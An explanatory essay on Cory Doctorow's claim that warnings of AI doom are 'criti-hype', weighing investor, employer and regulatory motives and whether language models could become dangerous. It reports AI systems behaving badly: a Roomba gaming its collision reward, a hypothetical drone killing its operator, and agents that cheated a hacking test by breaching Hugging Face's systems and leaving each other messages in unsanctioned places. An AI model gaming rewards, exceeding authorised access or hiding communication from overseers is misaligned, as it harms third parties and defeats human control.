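# Cory Doctorow's argument that warnings of AI doom are "criti-hype"

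## What criti-hype is and how Doctorow came to apply it to AI

Criti-hype is criticism of a technology that accepts and spreads its makers' exaggerated claims about its power. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word in 2021 to describe criticism of products such as social media and self-driving cars. Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology critic, began using it within days, and since 2023 he has applied it to warnings that AI could wipe out humanity. In his view, people who issue or repeat such warnings advertise AI by telling investors and customers that it is immensely powerful.

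Doctorow writes fiction and nonfiction. The University of Utah, which had him as a podcast guest, describes him as a longtime contributor to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. He worked out most of the AI argument on Pluralistic, his ad-free blog and newsletter of links and essays. He then published a book, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, in 2026. In Ars Technica's *How to burst the AI bubble* (2026), he said he wrote the book because he was sick of talking about AI, and that he now has to talk about it.

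A large language model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Today's chatbots run on such models, and so do AI agents, which use a model in a loop with software tools so that it can act, see the result and act again. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. AI doom is the prospect that AI systems kill or permanently disempower humanity, and people who think it likely are often called doomers. According to Thelot in *The AI Apocalypse*, doomers and AI optimists both believe that machines will at some moment overtake human intelligence and set off an "intelligence explosion", but the optimists expect abundance afterwards and the doomers expect catastrophe.

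Doctorow rejects that picture. In his book he calls a language model a "word-guessing app" and denies that more chips and more data will ever turn one into a superintelligence. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety* quotes this passage to dispute it. His denial matters because a warning only counts as criti-hype if it exaggerates the power it describes.

### Vinsel's essay

Lee Vinsel is an associate professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, according to his author page at Places Journal. He and Andrew Russell wrote *The Innovation Delusion*, a book about how an obsession with the new disrupts more important work. His February 2021 essay, "You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype", makes a similar complaint about critics of technology.

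*The postman always rings twice*, by the writer Rob Horning, describes how criti-hype works. Developers, executives and entrepreneurs promise that a new technology will soon transform society. Vinsel's examples include AI, self-driving cars, genetic engineering, the "sharing economy", blockchain and cryptocurrencies. Critics then accept the prediction but present the outcome as certain doom. Vinsel's main example is social media, where critics of manipulation repeated, and even strengthened, the industry's dubious claims about how well its marketing worked.

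Vinsel blames much of this on research funding. Funders pay for work on whatever is "emerging", so scholars move from one new technology to the next, studying the ethics of risks that remain speculative. He calls them "the professional concern trolls of technoculture", after the internet slang for people who feign worry. Horning notes that later writers applied the term "criti-hype" to fears of an all-powerful AI gone rogue, arguing that such fears draw attention away from the effects of automation and the biases built into data. Horning adds that such critics treat a technology as a force of nature, as if nobody had decided to build it and nobody profited from it, which makes regulation look pointless.

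Vinsel published a separate essay in April 2024 on what critics should study instead. Neil Selwyn, a professor of education at Monash University, summarises it in Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is*. Vinsel advises critics to begin with suffering that is happening now, such as unsafe housing, dirty water, a lack of medicine or stress, and only then to ask what part technology plays in it. His model is Julia Ticona's research on people in insecure jobs. Ticona found her subjects in phone shops, petrol stations and convenience stores, and gradually learned how mobile phones fitted into their working lives. Researchers had usually worried about poor people's lack of access to technology, but Ticona's subjects pointed to harms from being connected to a labour market that profits from their insecurity.

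Selwyn finds criti-hype in his own field. Scholars of education write critiques of emotion-detecting AI and brainwave headbands in classrooms, though hardly any schools use either. He considers the objection that critics who look ahead might stop a harm before it spreads, and answers that scathing articles are probably not why such products fail. He may be right about headbands, but as a general rule, starting from present harms will miss any harm that has not happened yet, even if the forecast of it is sound.

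### Facebook and the mind-control claim

Doctorow made the argument before he used the term "criti-hype." In August 2020 he published *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism*, a long rebuttal of Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2020), in *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, summarized its claim as being that the problem with the big technology companies is their monopoly, not their surveillance. Schneier thought the problem was both.

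Doctorow used Vinsel's term to name what he thought such critics were doing, and he made the case most fully in a September 2021 post. In *Facebook thrives on criticism of "disinformation"*, Doctorow (2021) says Facebook assures advertisers that its data and machine learning can bypass people's critical faculties and get them to buy things. Facebook's critics say the same machinery bypasses those faculties to poison people's minds with disinformation. Both accounts credit Facebook with the same power to persuade, so advertisers who listen to the critics hear that its advertising works extremely well.

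Doctorow finds this odd, since the same critics rightly accuse Facebook of lying about nearly everything else. He thinks the company can live with the charge. He quotes Peter Thiel, an early investor and board member, who would "rather be seen as evil than incompetent". Doctorow says the important word in the phrase "evil genius" is "genius".

The following April he made the same complaint about Barack Obama, who in a speech at Stanford University had blamed "the algorithm" for spreading conspiracy theories. In Pluralistic's *Don't believe Obama's Big Tech criti-hype* he pointed out that Google and Facebook charge a large premium for advertisements because they claim to control behaviour, and that a former president had now vouched for that claim.

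Doctorow's criticism of Obama holds only if the claim that advertisements control minds is exaggerated. If the claim were accurate, Obama would have told the truth, and any help to Google's sales would be a side effect. Doctorow gives two examples to try to show that it is exaggerated. Procter & Gamble stopped spending $100 million a year on online advertising and saw no drop in sales. Facebook enrolled 61 million users, without their consent, in an experiment on whether it could get them to vote, and 280,000 people voted whom the experimenters had expected to stay home. Doctorow puts the effect at 0.39%, or about four extra voters in an average precinct of 1,100. His own totals give 0.46%, or about five voters, but the difference doesn't affect his argument.

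The evidence is decent but not conclusive. Procter & Gamble's experience shows that one very large advertiser wasted money, but it doesn't show that targeted persuasion never works. Doctorow concedes that 280,000 votes in a single state would have changed the result of many important elections. The figures do rule out anything like the mind control that both Facebook's salespeople and its critics described.

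His rival explanation is that the platforms are good at finding people and much less good at convincing them. A seller of cheerleading uniforms can reach cheerleaders, and people with a taste for conspiracy theories can reach each other. A government that thinks Facebook's owners have extraordinary powers of persuasion will want to tame them and put those powers to better use. Doctorow wants governments to treat them as ordinary monopolists instead, and weaken them by taking away their market power.

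### The drone that killed its operator

Doctorow (2023), in *Ayyyyyy Eyeeeee*, extended the argument from advertising to AI with a story about a drone. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, had told an air combat conference about a simulation of an AI-controlled drone. The drone had orders to kill the enemy and to obey its operator, even if told to hold fire, and it resolved the conflict by killing the operator. News outlets repeated the story widely. The Royal Aeronautical Society, where Hamilton had given the talk, then told the technology site Motherboard that Hamilton admitted he had misspoken. The Air Force had not run the simulation, and the drone came from a "thought experiment" that originated outside the military.

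The story seems to embarrass the Air Force. Doctorow observes that it makes a fairly good case against any autonomous weapons, which makes it a strange story for an officer in Hamilton's position to invent. His explanation is that the lie has a business model, because it makes the drone sound powerful as well as dangerous.

The drone in the story would have to work out that a particular person in a control tower stood between it and its targets, and then act to remove that person. Anyone who believes the story therefore believes that the Air Force has a machine that can reason about people, orders and obstacles. Firing at the wrong side then sounds like a defect that engineers can fix. Doctorow, writing in the voice of an enthusiast, says that once the rough edges are filed off, the drone will find angles that human operators miss.

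In the same post, Doctorow gives an example of what engineers call reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measure its makers chose but defeats their purpose. A Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, was programmed with a reward for avoiding collisions, but its collision sensor was on the front. After some trial and error, it began driving backwards, battering the furniture and itself without triggering the sensor. The drone story describes the same kind of failure, but the Roomba story doesn't make the machine seem brilliant.

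Doctorow accepts that AI systems fail in dangerous ways, and much of the post lists examples: programs that reproduce racial bias in lending and parole, insiders who tamper with training data, an image classifier that mistakes a turtle for an assault rifle. He objects to accounts that treat such failures as proof of genius.

Hamilton's story has two weaknesses as a model case of criti-hype. The retraction shows that the simulation never took place, but not that such a failure could never happen, and the Society called the scenarios behind the thought experiment plausible in its statement. Doctorow also has no evidence of why Hamilton told the story. He shows that it could have served the Air Force, but Hamilton would have given the same talk if he had got carried away with a vivid hypothetical.

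### From critics to companies

Hamilton's position also didn't fit Vinsel's definition. Vinsel had in mind outside critics who ought to doubt an industry's claims about itself but end up repeating them, but Hamilton ran AI testing for the service whose drone he was describing.

Doctorow used the word loosely from the beginning. His first post on it, *Criti-Hype* (Pluralistic, 2 February 2021), covers critics of advertising, but also technologists who confess to being evil geniuses and AI scientists who announce that they are about to put masses of people out of work. The scientists seem to admit a sin, he writes, while "overpromising on their AI". Motherboard's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a blurb for a podcast about Vinsel's essay, makes the same shift from critics to sellers, describing stories of technological ruin as what people tell you "when they're selling something".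 In November 2023 Doctorow also tagged as "criti-hype" his post *The real AI fight*, about effective altruists and effective accelerationists, two movements at odds over how fast to build AI.

By the autumn of 2026, some writers were using the insiders' version as the definition of criti-hype. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, describes it as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". Jones was responding to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left the AI company Anthropic for fear that AI would wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, who leads work there on making AI systems behave as intended, then put the chance of that at 10% within about ten years. Jones complains that neither offered evidence and that journalists repeated the numbers without asking for any. The journalists fit Vinsel's definition well, but Coxon is a a weak example of an insider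 promoting the technology, having just quit the company that makes it.

Others made the accusation in the same weeks. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that when insiders warn of extinction, they are implying that their own work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls doom a story that the AI industry itself has imposed. Doctorow had been more cautious in April, when he called worry about intelligent AI "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy" on his Tumblr account mostlysignssomeportents (2026). He added that he saw some of the doomers as kindred spirits.

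Accusing a company of criti-hype takes different evidence from accusing an outside critic. To support the charge against a critic, the accuser has to show that the critic repeats a company's boast and that the boast is exaggerated. The critic's motives do not matter, so the charge could apply to Obama even if he had no wish to help Google sell advertisements. When the company itself issues the warning, the accuser still has to show exaggeration, but repeating the company's claims proves nothing because they are the speaker's own. The accuser also has to show either that the speakers do not believe what they say or that the warnings bring in customers and capital whatever the speakers believe.

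Doctorow can check a boast this way when it concerns the present. In Pluralistic's *Bragging about replacing coders with AI is a sales-pitch* (2025), he used job figures to challenge technology companies that presented their layoffs as proof of how well AI replaces programmers. Technology job listings had fallen 36% since ChatGPT's debut, but listings in general had fallen by about as much, and the companies had mostly cut back on hiring marketers, assistants and human resources staff. No such figures exist for a forecast of extinction, so there the argument relies much more on motive.

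However, Doctorow has largely stopped accusing AI insiders of lying about their fears. In *LLMs are real, AI is fake*, Doctorow (2026) returned to the 2023 post, whose title mimics a spooky moan of "AI". He now wrote that AI insiders have told each other ghost stories for so long that they have terrified themselves, which is how one company can expand its sales force while its staff panic about ending humanity. Five days later, in *On the sincerity of AI bosses*, Doctorow (2026) began with the idea of a coalition whose members want incompatible things, which seems to leave room for believers and salespeople in the same firm. In *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, Emily Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) take a similar line, calling doom the narrative of Big Tech but also saying that a subculture in the industry "fervently believes" it is building a machine god.

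If the fear is sincere, most of these warnings are not a "cynical marketing ploy". The accusation then depends on whether frightening people about a product helps a company sell it.

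## Whether AI companies gain from warnings about their own products

Doctorow thinks warnings of doom help AI companies in three ways. In a speech in December 2025, he argued that the warnings attract investors, who pay for a product that sounds powerful enough to end the world, and convince employers that it can replace their staff. In September 2026, four days after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down, Doctorow added that the warnings also prompt governments to halt a race that the companies cannot afford.

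### Investors

The text of the speech, published on Pluralistic as *The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Criticizing AI* (2025), begins with how investors price shares. A share is a claim on a company's future earnings, so investors pay more for each dollar of current earnings if they expect the company to grow. Doctorow says they pay $10 for each dollar Target earns and $36 for each dollar Amazon earns. If investors decided that Amazon had stopped growing and priced it like Target, it would lose about 72% of its value even if its earnings stayed the same.

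A growing company can also hire people and buy rivals with its own shares, which it can issue at will, while a slower-growing company such as Target needs cash. When Facebook reported slightly slower US growth than it had expected in early 2022, investors cut its value by $240 billion in one day. Doctorow infers that a company that already dominates its market must keep promising new sources of growth, and he counts the metaverse, cryptocurrency and AI among those promises. He says executives care less about making AI work than about keeping investors convinced, but he doesn't say they expect it to fail.

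Warnings of doom help AI companies because a machine able to destroy the world should also be able to earn a lot of money. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the same point about customers, writing that an AI that can wipe out civilisation "can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". He adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are both aiming for trillion-dollar stock market listings.

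The share-price theory suits Google, Meta and Amazon better than OpenAI and Anthropic, which need outside money but have no saturated monopoly to distract investors from. Doom also plays only a small part in the speech. Doctorow says there that investors fund AI companies because they promise to replace workers, a growth story he attributes to Morgan Stanley and puts at $13 trillion. He groups AI safety with deepfake pornography and AI art as things that hardly affect investment. He jokes that a ban on turning people into paperclips would cost AI companies nothing, because none of them forecasts any income from it. The paperclips come from a thought experiment about an AI that uses up everything, including people, in pursuit of a trivial goal. On this account, warnings of extinction at most help to advertise the promise to replace workers.

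### Employers

Doctorow illustrates that promise with a hospital. An AI salesman proposes that the hospital fire nine-tenths of its radiologists, save $20 million a year, and give half of the savings to the AI company. The remaining radiologists check the machine's diagnoses at great speed and take the blame for its mistakes. Doctorow denies that AI can do the job, but he thinks a salesman can persuade the boss that it can.

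Critics of a product can help sell it. When illustrators protest that image generators will destroy their livelihoods, they also tell employers, who would like to spend less on wages, that the generators work. This is criti-hype in Vinsel's original sense. In September 2026 Doctorow extended the point to warnings of doom, arguing that cynics in AI companies spread these warnings so that customers will mistake "modestly useful utility software" for an early superintelligence that can replace all their employees.

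Doctorow's evidence that employers are easy to persuade comes mostly from one consultant, Nikhil Suresh, who has talked to hundreds of executives and their subordinates. *Why businesses lie about AI* (Doctorow, 2026) retells Suresh's findings. At the larger firms Suresh studied, people kept their jobs or won promotion only if they said they believed in AI. One division rebuilt its software for AI agents, found that only ten users had tried it, and then committed to agents again. Suresh reports that none of the corporate AI projects he saw in a year and a half succeeded. Companies with working software need consultants less, so his sample probably leans towards failure. The executives he describes buy AI because their colleagues and rivals do, not because it might kill them.

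Television advertising is a more direct guide to what the companies think sells. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes of empowerment and efficiency, with AI organising book clubs and writing children's fan letters. The companies may talk differently to investors, but their commercials sell the public convenience. Serazio's explanation is that people dislike AI and need to feel at home with it, and warnings of extinction seem unlikely to help with that.

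### A truce in the AI race

Doctorow's argument about governments is newer and more detailed. He set it out on 16 September in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* (Doctorow, 2026) and published a lightly edited version in the Nerve two days later.

Doctorow begins by claiming that the large AI companies lose money on every new customer and every new use, and lose more with each generation of models. The companies deny this, but Doctorow replies that their evidence is weak and that those that say they are already profitable have invented their own definition of profit. He supports this with links to other people's reporting and gives no figures himself.

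He then supposes, for the sake of argument, that the companies are about to make money on each use. They would still have to recover the cost of training their models, and he thinks competition would prevent it. Customers can change chatbot supplier with very little expense, time or trouble. Doctorow says that when Anthropic released a major update to Claude, all of OpenAI's best customers moved over almost overnight. The Nerve version, *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products* (Doctorow, 2026), reduces this to "scores" of them. He also asked makers of AI gadgets at a trade show what they would do if their chatbot supplier raised its prices, and every one said they could switch with a click.

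A company in this position can't keep earning money from one model, because as soon as it finishes, a rival releases a better one and the customers leave. It then has to start on the next model. Doctorow calls this a Red Queen's race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. The companies could escape by agreeing to stop competing, but antitrust law forbids such agreements. Chinese developers also publish "open-weight" models, which customers can download and run themselves, and which Doctorow puts only four months behind the best American ones. If the American companies stopped, the Chinese models would catch up.

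Doctorow argues that a superintelligence scare would remove both obstacles. Once the government accepts that the next generation of models might kill everyone, it has to let the companies halt together and has a reason to ban the Chinese models.

The market looks much as he describes it. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. A company that spends heavily to reach a level of ability can therefore charge a premium for it only briefly, and the free Chinese models shorten that period further. Both facts give the leading companies a motive for a truce. But the companies don't necessarily lose money on each use, because running a model of a given ability also gets cheaper.

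Doctorow's precedents are less helpful. He cites a secret advertising deal between Google and Facebook, Google's payments of more than $20 billion a year to Apple, and agreements among technology firms not to hire each other's engineers. These suggest that big technology companies will avoid competition if they can. But OpenAI and Anthropic are not parties to the two deals he names, and none of the three precedents involved publicly asking the government for permission.

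### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. First, AI had begun to speed up that development, so progress might become too fast for anyone to control the results. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

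He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others followed. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Parts of Amodei's proposal closely fit Doctorow's theory. He writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, and that a coordinated slowdown would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But the theory fits poorly with his statement that pacing does not mean halting, because companies would keep paying to train models, though each model might earn money for longer before a rival replaced it. He also seeks an agreement with China, whereas Doctorow's theory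 predicts a ban on Chinese models.

A halt would also be hard to reconcile with Doctorow's account of investors. If share prices depend on a promise of endless growth, a company that asks the government to restrain its growth puts its valuation at risk. The company could argue that profits from existing models would make up for the loss, but it would then be asking investors to value it more like a mature company such as Target.

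*'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* (Hendrix, 2026) collected the first reactions. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both endorsed Amodei's call. David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, supported slowing down but told the companies to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". He suspected a different commercial motive from the one Doctorow alleges. In Sacks's view, making models safer is good business, because companies whose models enable a damaging cyberattack could face enormous claims for compensation and customers already avoid models that behave unpredictably. If Sacks is right about customers, employers should be less willing to buy from an AI company that calls its own product uncontrollable.

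Ingham (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations*, reports that Cohere, a rival developer, objected to Anthropic's call for joint standards. Smaller companies would have reason to object if the standards favoured the largest. The plan had an unpromising start in Washington, where President Trump said he was unconcerned about AI risks and wanted to stay ahead of China, and the Speaker of the House said that making AI safe was the companies' job.

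Amodei returned to the subject in November with proposals for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles, including mandatory testing and audits and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Large companies can usually afford auditors more easily than small ones, so an audit requirement would suit a large company seeking protection from smaller competitors. But a speed limit would restrict the leading companies first.

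### Believers and cynics

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, shares Doctorow's view of the technology. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence and that larger language models won't be nearly enough. But unlike Doctorow, he thinks the people who fear superintelligence mean what they say.

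The day before, Newport (2026) had argued in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that the companies were acting "outside market interest". The systems that alarm their staff are agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few safety checks. Most customers don't need these, and Newport thinks, though he offers no figures, that OpenAI and Anthropic could stop developing them with almost no loss of projected revenue. He guesses that the companies persist because their leaders believe such agents will bring about a superintelligence that either saves the world or destroys it.

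Newport repeated the case on a podcast, where he rejected the theory that the warnings are marketing or a bid for protective rules. Doctorow replied on 17 September that people who believe the warnings share boardrooms with cynics who are happy to spread the fear if it raises the share price, and that each group thinks it is using the other.

Large organisations plausibly contain both believers and cynics, but this makes the theory hard to refute. A frightened executive counts as a believer and a calm one as a cynic, so nothing that any one person says or does is evidence against it. The theory can still make predictions about groups. If the cynics are executives, for example, concern should fall with seniority, but Newport quotes Samuel Marks of Anthropic as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". A cynic would presumably claim to be concerned too, so private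 messages and minutes would be better evidence than public statements.

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) quotes the *New Yorker* on OpenAI in 2017. Amodei, who worked there at the time, had hired an ethics adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of AI labs to avert a dangerous arms race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. That looks like Doctorow's mixed boardroom. But in Hedley's account, Brockman saw no commercial use for the safety plan, and a cynic of the kind Doctorow describes would have seized on it.

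### Warnings that came early or cost something

Alexander's main argument is that Amodei's concern about AI predates Anthropic. Amodei was debating the danger of superintelligence in October 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and he had no job in technology. In a 2017 podcast he was already hoping that AI developers could cooperate on safety. Doctorow attributes the call for a truce to a price war over chatbots, but Amodei wanted the labs to cooperate years before they had chatbots to sell. A company can still profit from an old belief and choose when to publicise it, but the record makes it very unlikely that Amodei invented the fear to rescue Anthropic's finances.

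People outside the companies worry too. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Ball would answer that the industry has set the terms of the debate for years, so outsiders may be repeating its ideas. Yet Ball's list of earlier warnings includes ones from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a 2014 book, and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom was selling AI.

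Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that his warning was not a marketing stunt. Hubinger, who supported Coxon but stayed at Anthropic, added that the company did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence safe. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up shares worth millions of dollars, which would make it unlikely that he was trying to promote Anthropic.

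Serazio replies that such warnings help to sell AI whether or not the speaker intends it. Nothing Coxon might have sacrificed would refute that claim, but it needs evidence that the warnings affect buyers, and Serazio's reasoning about what customers ought to conclude isn't such evidence. Newport heard the same warnings and endorsed a boycott of both companies' consumer products.

Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies train their models on, would profit as much as anyone if fear of AI brought money into the whole industry. But its chief executive, Jensen Huang, suggested that the alarm over AI-driven cyberattacks is also a sales pitch, according to Hsiao (2026), in *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs*. In August he had said that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. By 19 September he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero, according to Dina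 (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*.

Doctorow sees this as the moment the coalition split, because Nvidia's best customers had asked everyone to stop buying its products. He exaggerates what they asked for, but a slower race would probably mean fewer chip orders, so Huang had an obvious interest in opposing it. That supports Doctorow's view that companies follow their interests. It also suggests that the call for restraint threatened spending on AI, which is odd for a campaign meant to attract investment.

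The warnings have also been used against the companies in court. In November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* reports that the suit cites company leaders' own statements that AI could threaten humanity. The case may test Doctorow's theory, since a court order against all five companies would impose something like the truce he says they want. If they fight the suit hard, he will have to explain why, perhaps by saying that they want a truce only on their own terms.

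The Federal Trade Commission's investigation is weaker evidence that such warnings hurt the companies. The agency, which enforces US consumer protection law, subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI and then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could be expensive and might change how it designs its models. But the investigation began in the summer, before Coxon resigned, and reportedly concerns safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, so the companies might have faced it even without any warnings of extinction from their staff.

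### Warnings that helped to found the companies

In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) describes the warnings as sincere but says they brought in money anyway. He argues that the doomers inspired clever and ambitious people to build superintelligence by telling them it was possible and would be supremely powerful.

He traces this through three companies. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, donated to an institute founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent doomer, and met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference and helped found OpenAI months later. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that worried about AI risk, gave OpenAI, then still a nonprofit, $30 million in 2017. Amodei and his sister Daniela later left OpenAI to start Anthropic, citing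 safety, and soon received $500 million from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, another donor to such causes. Landau-Taylor says that in 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement whether their campaign might speed AI up, and that they agreed it might but didn't seem very interested in the question.

This is better evidence that warnings attract capital than anything in Doctorow's speech, because it includes names and sums. But the mechanism is different. Many of these backers thought AI was dangerous and wanted careful people to build it first, whereas the investors Doctorow describes hear about the danger and think of profits. The evidence also comes from the years when the companies were small, and worried philanthropists would supply little of the money for a trillion-dollar listing.

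Landau-Taylor's forecast for governments also contradicts Doctorow's. He expects that a US government convinced of AI's power would develop it for the military, as it has done with other powerful technologies, rather than regulate it to a halt. If he is right, a company that tries to frighten the government into pausing the AI race could instead bring the race more funding.

A speaker's motive can be a good reason to demand more evidence for a warning, but it does not settle whether the warning is true. If a financial interest were enough to refute a claim about AI, it would refute Huang's estimate of zero as well as Amodei's fears. It would also refute the reassurances about extinction from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who, as Alexander points out, runs a $3 billion AI company. Newport believes the people giving the warnings are sincere but thinks they are wrong, and he bases his case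 on what language models can do.

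## Whether language models could become dangerous in the way the warnings say

A warning about a product exaggerates only if the product cannot do what people fear, or is much less likely to do it than they say. *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, a podcast episode for the legal site Lawfare (Rozenshtein, Klonick and colleagues, 2026), introduces Doctorow as arguing that the investment bubble and new working arrangements matter more than what the technology can or can't do. That may be true of the AI boom in general, but calling the warnings criti-hype requires a view of what the technology can do.

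### The horse and the locomotive

Doctorow held his view of the technology before ChatGPT was released. In *Full Employment*, a July column for the science fiction magazine Locus, Doctorow (2020) wrote that he could see no path from steady improvements in machine learning to a general AI, any more than from better horse-breeding to an internal combustion engine. In his 2026 book, he repeats the analogy with a locomotive instead of an engine, saying that no horse will ever give birth to one.

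*Past Performance is Not Indicative of Future Results* (Doctorow, November 2020) describes machine learning as a tool for statistical inference, which finds what tends to go with what in its training data. If a phone's owner usually types "darling" after "hey", the phone learns to suggest "darling". Doctorow thinks a language model does the same on a far larger scale, and he calls it "spicy autocomplete". He argues that more words and more computing power will not turn such a program into a conscious being.

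Doctorow gives a fuller version of this argument in *Is There Life After AI?* (2026), an interview with Jacobin. Programmers of older AI systems built a model of the subject into the software, such as the board, pieces and rules of chess. Doctorow calls today's systems "theory-free" because developers feed them all the data they can collect and let them search for statistical relationships. Such a system may conclude that A causes B when B requires both A and a second factor that accompanies A 99.9999% of the time. Developers try to fix this by adding data until the rare exceptions show up. A language model still doesn't know what a chessboard is, he says, so it sometimes moves a piece onto a square where it already has one.

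He does think the technology is useful. In a May 2025 post on Pluralistic, he reported that programmers working on their own projects like having a model write small automated tools, which frees them for harder problems. He calls people who are assisted by a machine in this way centaurs. A reverse centaur has to assist the machine, for example by checking its code all day for mistakes that are unusually hard to spot. The horse analogy also allows for machine minds in principle, since engineers did eventually build locomotives, though not by breeding horses.

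The analogy works if language models, like horses, have a limit well below what people fear. But Doctorow's evidence for such a limit is mostly that he can't see a way past it. His own explanation of why developers add data describes a method that improves with scale, and researchers have found that models improve fairly predictably as they grow and train on more data. This may not continue or lead to superintelligence, but sceptics have misjudged such obstacles before. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander recalls people saying that AI might become dangerous if someone could "magically" get billions of dollars' worth of computing power, which companies then got by ordinary means.

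Developers also no longer rely on text prediction alone. After a model has learned from text, they train it further by rewarding it for solving problems, so it can learn methods that nobody wrote down. "Word-guessing app" is a fair description of how a model produces its output, but readers can infer little from it about how hard a problem the model can solve.

In a December 2025 speech, Doctorow said that no one can predict the future, and that this is good because it means people can change it (Pluralistic, 2025). That is a reason to distrust confident forecasts of doom and, equally, any confident forecast that language models will never lead to anything much more capable.

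### Competence without a mind

Much of Doctorow's case concerns consciousness and intention. In *The Claude Delusion*, Doctorow (2026) compares a chatbot's words to a sunset as an atheist sees it, which may be beautiful although nobody chose the colours. People automatically look for a mind behind anything that talks, so in his view the users are the ones who hallucinate when they talk to a chatbot. He holds that the systems have nothing to form an intention with.

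Doctorow (2026), in *Separable*, writes that "no one is home inside the AI" and explains the illusion that someone is with a story about Thomas Edison. From 1915 to 1925, Edison toured the United States with a show in which live performers and a phonograph played behind curtains, and audiences mistook the phonograph for a live performance. The records hissed and crackled, but until then every performance had come with a performer, so people only learned to tell the two apart after hearing a few records. Doctorow thinks the same is happening with chatbots, which many people once mistook for humans and now recognise at once.

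He may well be right about that, but the usual argument for AI doom doesn't require the system to be conscious. It requires that a system competently pursue a goal that conflicts with what people want, and that people fail to stop it in time. A chess program has no wish to win, yet it finds a new attack against each defence and beats the best human players. People who fear superintelligence are worried about that kind of competence beyond chess.

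Doctorow's own history of the field supports the warnings. He told Jacobin that people use the label "AI" for whatever they currently believe only a conscious mind can do, and drop it once they realise that a machine is doing it without consciousness. If he is right, people have overestimated what requires consciousness since the 1950s. He also argues in *Separable* that there can be paintings without painters and mathematics without mathematicians. If so, there can presumably be attacks that nobody intends.

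In 2023, Doctorow used the example of a Roomba that learned to drive backwards to explain that a system told to maximise some outcome will do so "even if that means cheating". The robot didn't need to understand furniture to cheat. Safety researchers fear the same failure in systems that have more options than a Roomba, which can only damage a room and which its owner can pick up.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

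Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and the tests they use on them. According to a chronology by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the company disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an AI agent system had breached some of its computers. It did not yet know which language model the system used. Five days later, OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own and that it had been testing them on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability that academics in the United States and Germany had designed. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, explains that the agents had tried to solve the test by looking for the answers on Hugging Face.

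Doctorow denies that a chatbot was directing the operation. In his account, a simple program describes the task to the chatbot and asks what to do. The program carries out the suggestion, adds the result to its notes and asks again. The chatbot's suggestions come from published records of contests in which human hackers attack practice targets. He says a bad guess usually leads such a system into a dead end, but the system may also imitate contestants who broke the rules. When OpenAI's agents left each other messages in places they were not supposed to use, he argues, they were repeating a trick American schoolchildren have known for about twenty years, and the messages sounded like film dialogue because young hackers like to boast in that style.

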